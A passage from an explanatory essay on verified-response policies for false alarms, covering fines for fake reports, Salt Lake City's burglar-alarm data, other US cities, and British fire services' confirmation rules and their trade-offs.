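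Punishing only deliberate fakes avoids most of this problem, provided honest witnesses trust the authorities to recognise a mistake. But the threat of punishment works only if forgers are likely enough to be caught. If a fake report costs £10 to send and the halt is worth £1,000 to the sender, the expected penalty has to be at least £990 to remove the profit. That means a fine of £99,000 if the police catch one forger in 100, or about £5,000 if they catch one in five. A saboteur in another country may face no risk of punishment.

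Alarm owners are much easier to charge for false reports, because each alarm has an address and its owner can repair it. Burglar alarm calls fell by 21% after Los Angeles began to penalise locations with two false alarms a year, according to Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*. The penalties saved police time, but they did not make a given alarm more likely to be real, since 96% of the alarms that police were sent to were false, virtually the same share as before.

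### Salt Lake City stops answering burglar alarms

Salt Lake City, Utah, had also tried fines. Owners got four free police responses to false alarms and then paid $100 for each additional one, but 99% of alarms were still false. From 1 December 2000, police responded to a burglar alarm only after an eyewitness had found signs of a break-in, a policy known as *verified response*. The witness was usually a private guard, whose visit cost about $35. Police still answered panic, robbery and duress alarms, which a person sets off deliberately.

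*Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) gives the city's figures. The response time is measured from dispatch to arrival and covers the most urgent calls of every kind.

| Year | Alarms police responded to | Of those, valid | Response time (minutes:seconds) | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 97 | 10:03 | 2,831 |
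| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 12:04 | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 11:12 | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 5:32 | 2,512 |
| 2008 | 619 | 7 | 4:39 | 2,022 |
| 2016 | 350 | – | 6:08 | 1,727 |

Alarm responses fell by about 90% immediately and stayed low. The policy's effect on response times is less certain. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* credits the policy with an improvement of "nearly one minute", which matches the first year's drop of 52 seconds but not the much larger drop a year later. The widening of nearby motorways may also have shortened response times, but the number of patrol officers fell from 239 to 198 in the policy's first year, which should have lengthened them.

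Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted mix of cities that had resembled it before the policy but had no such policy themselves. Salt Lake City averaged 560 fewer burglaries a year than this mix, or 26% of its total for 2000. With other models, they estimated drops of 7% to 23%. They had alarm data from only nine comparison cities and do not claim that the policy caused the difference.

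Burglaries did rise at first. Bill LaRochelle, who worked for an alarm company, argued in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working* (2006) that the city had gained little. The city had 15,530 property crimes in 2000 and 15,859 in 2005, while property crime was falling in the rest of the country. In a survey commissioned by an alarm-industry foundation, 65% of the city's voters wanted police to respond without waiting for verification. But many property crimes are ones a burglar alarm could never detect, so the totals are poor evidence about this policy.

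Valid alarms fell from 64 to 5 in a year, but these figures don't show how many burglaries went undetected. Some of the missing alarms may appear in police records as calls from guards, and others may have been break-ins that no one reached in time.

The policy also seems to have reduced the number of alarms. New alarm permits fell by 62% from the five years before it began to the five years after. Some people may have decided that an alarm was not worth having without police backing. However, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that the local alarm industry said its sales were similar to those before the change.

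### Why police could afford to wait

Requiring confirmation of burglar alarms did little harm in Salt Lake City because police had been slow to respond. They had taken an average of 40 minutes to arrive, while the private guards who checked alarms under the new rule typically took 6 to 15. When a guard found a break-in, police treated the call as urgent.

Even a true alarm seldom led to an arrest. Blackstone and colleagues cite a study of California cities in which 16,000 responses led to eight arrests. At their figure of $75 to $160 per response, each arrest cost $150,000 to $320,000. In the threshold calculation, L was small because officers usually arrived too late to prevent much of the loss. A railway that halts trains in time can prevent nearly all of its loss, so it has far more to lose by waiting.

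Other cities had mixed results. Within two years after each city adopted verified response, false alarms reported to police had fallen by 97% in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, which rarely fined anyone and let officers answer alarms when they were not busy. San Jose became the eleventh US city to abandon the policy, according to *San Jose, Calif. Drops Verified Response Program After Spike in Burglaries* (Wolfe, 2019), which comes from an alarm-industry body.

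Seattle adopted a version in October 2024 that accepts more kinds of evidence. City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* lists audio, video, panic alarms and eyewitnesses. An alarm company's chief executive told FOX 13 Seattle that the industry could not upgrade 65,000 systems before the start date, so some owners with old but working alarms would lose police protection. Overall crime fell by 18% in 2025, according to Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026). That makes it less likely that the policy caused a surge in burglaries, but the police chief credited a wider policing plan for the fall, and crime might have fallen further without the policy.

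### British fire services ask for a phone call

British fire services have also moved towards requiring confirmation of automatic alarms, even though a fire can do far more harm than a burglary and grows while people check. Watts found that no English service with records required confirmation in the year to March 2000. By 2018, 25 of the 42 that answered the survey required it for at least one type of building. Some accept a second alarm in the same property, known as a "double knock", in place of an emergency call.

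| Service | What it no longer attends without confirmation | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, since July 2023 | Automatic alarms at workplaces such as shops, offices and factories | 52 fewer false call-outs a day |
| West Sussex | Automatic alarms at low-risk commercial buildings | 92 false call-outs in the last quarter of 2024, against 436 in the same quarter of 2021 |
| London, since October 2024 | Automatic alarms at most non-residential buildings, 7am to 8.30pm | Previously about 60 false call-outs a day to non-residential buildings, taking 23,500 firefighter hours a year |

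Scotland's reduction is equivalent to about 19,000 false alarm call-outs a year. Scottish Fire and Rescue Service's *Fire crews see reduction of 52 false alarm call outs every day* puts the earlier total at around 28,000, so call-outs fell by roughly two-thirds. The estimated reduction is based on nine months of data. It saved journeys and working hours, but that doesn't show whether engines reached real fires any sooner.

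All three services make exceptions for places where a delay is most likely to kill people. Scotland still sends crews immediately to hospitals, care homes, hotels and houses. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* adds schools, prisons, important historic buildings and sites that store dangerous substances. London also attends every automatic alarm at night, when there may be nobody in an office to make the call. These exceptions are one reason automatic alarms still accounted for 47,500, or 34%, of the brigade's incidents in 2025.

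The Fire Brigades Union objected strongly to earlier plans of this kind. In *Fire crews warn delaying response to automatic fire alarms* (2012), it forecast that 170 real fires a year in Devon and Somerset, and 290 in Merseyside, would get a delayed response. These forecasts cover fires first reported by an automatic alarm, including any that someone would have confirmed by phone within minutes, so they are not estimates of buildings or lives lost.

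West Sussex fire crews used to attend about 1,500 automatic alarms a year in commercial buildings, and 98.8% were false, according to West Sussex Fire & Rescue Service's *How we respond to automatic fire alarms*. The remaining 1.2% is about 18 alarms a year. How much harm the new policy does depends on how quickly someone confirms those 18, which the count of false call-outs doesn't measure.

The union also pointed out that confirming a report puts somebody in danger. Fire services tell people to get out of a building and stay out, but a person who has to confirm a fire may go back in to look for it. A railway that asked a caller to go closer to a cracked viaduct would be using an untrained person as its inspector. The railway should use a camera or a drone instead where it can.

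Scottish Fire and Rescue Service's *Unwanted Fire Alarm Signals (UFAS) Consultation* (2021) records a concern among participants at the service's 2021 workshop that stricter options for responding to alarms would leave control room staff with more "moral dilemmas". Participants gave the highest risk score to staying away from non-residential buildings unless someone rang to confirm a fire, even with an exemption for places where people sleep. Under the policy that Scotland adopted, call handlers ask a series of questions before deciding whether to send an engine. A frightened caller, or one who speaks little English, may answer badly even when the building is on fire.
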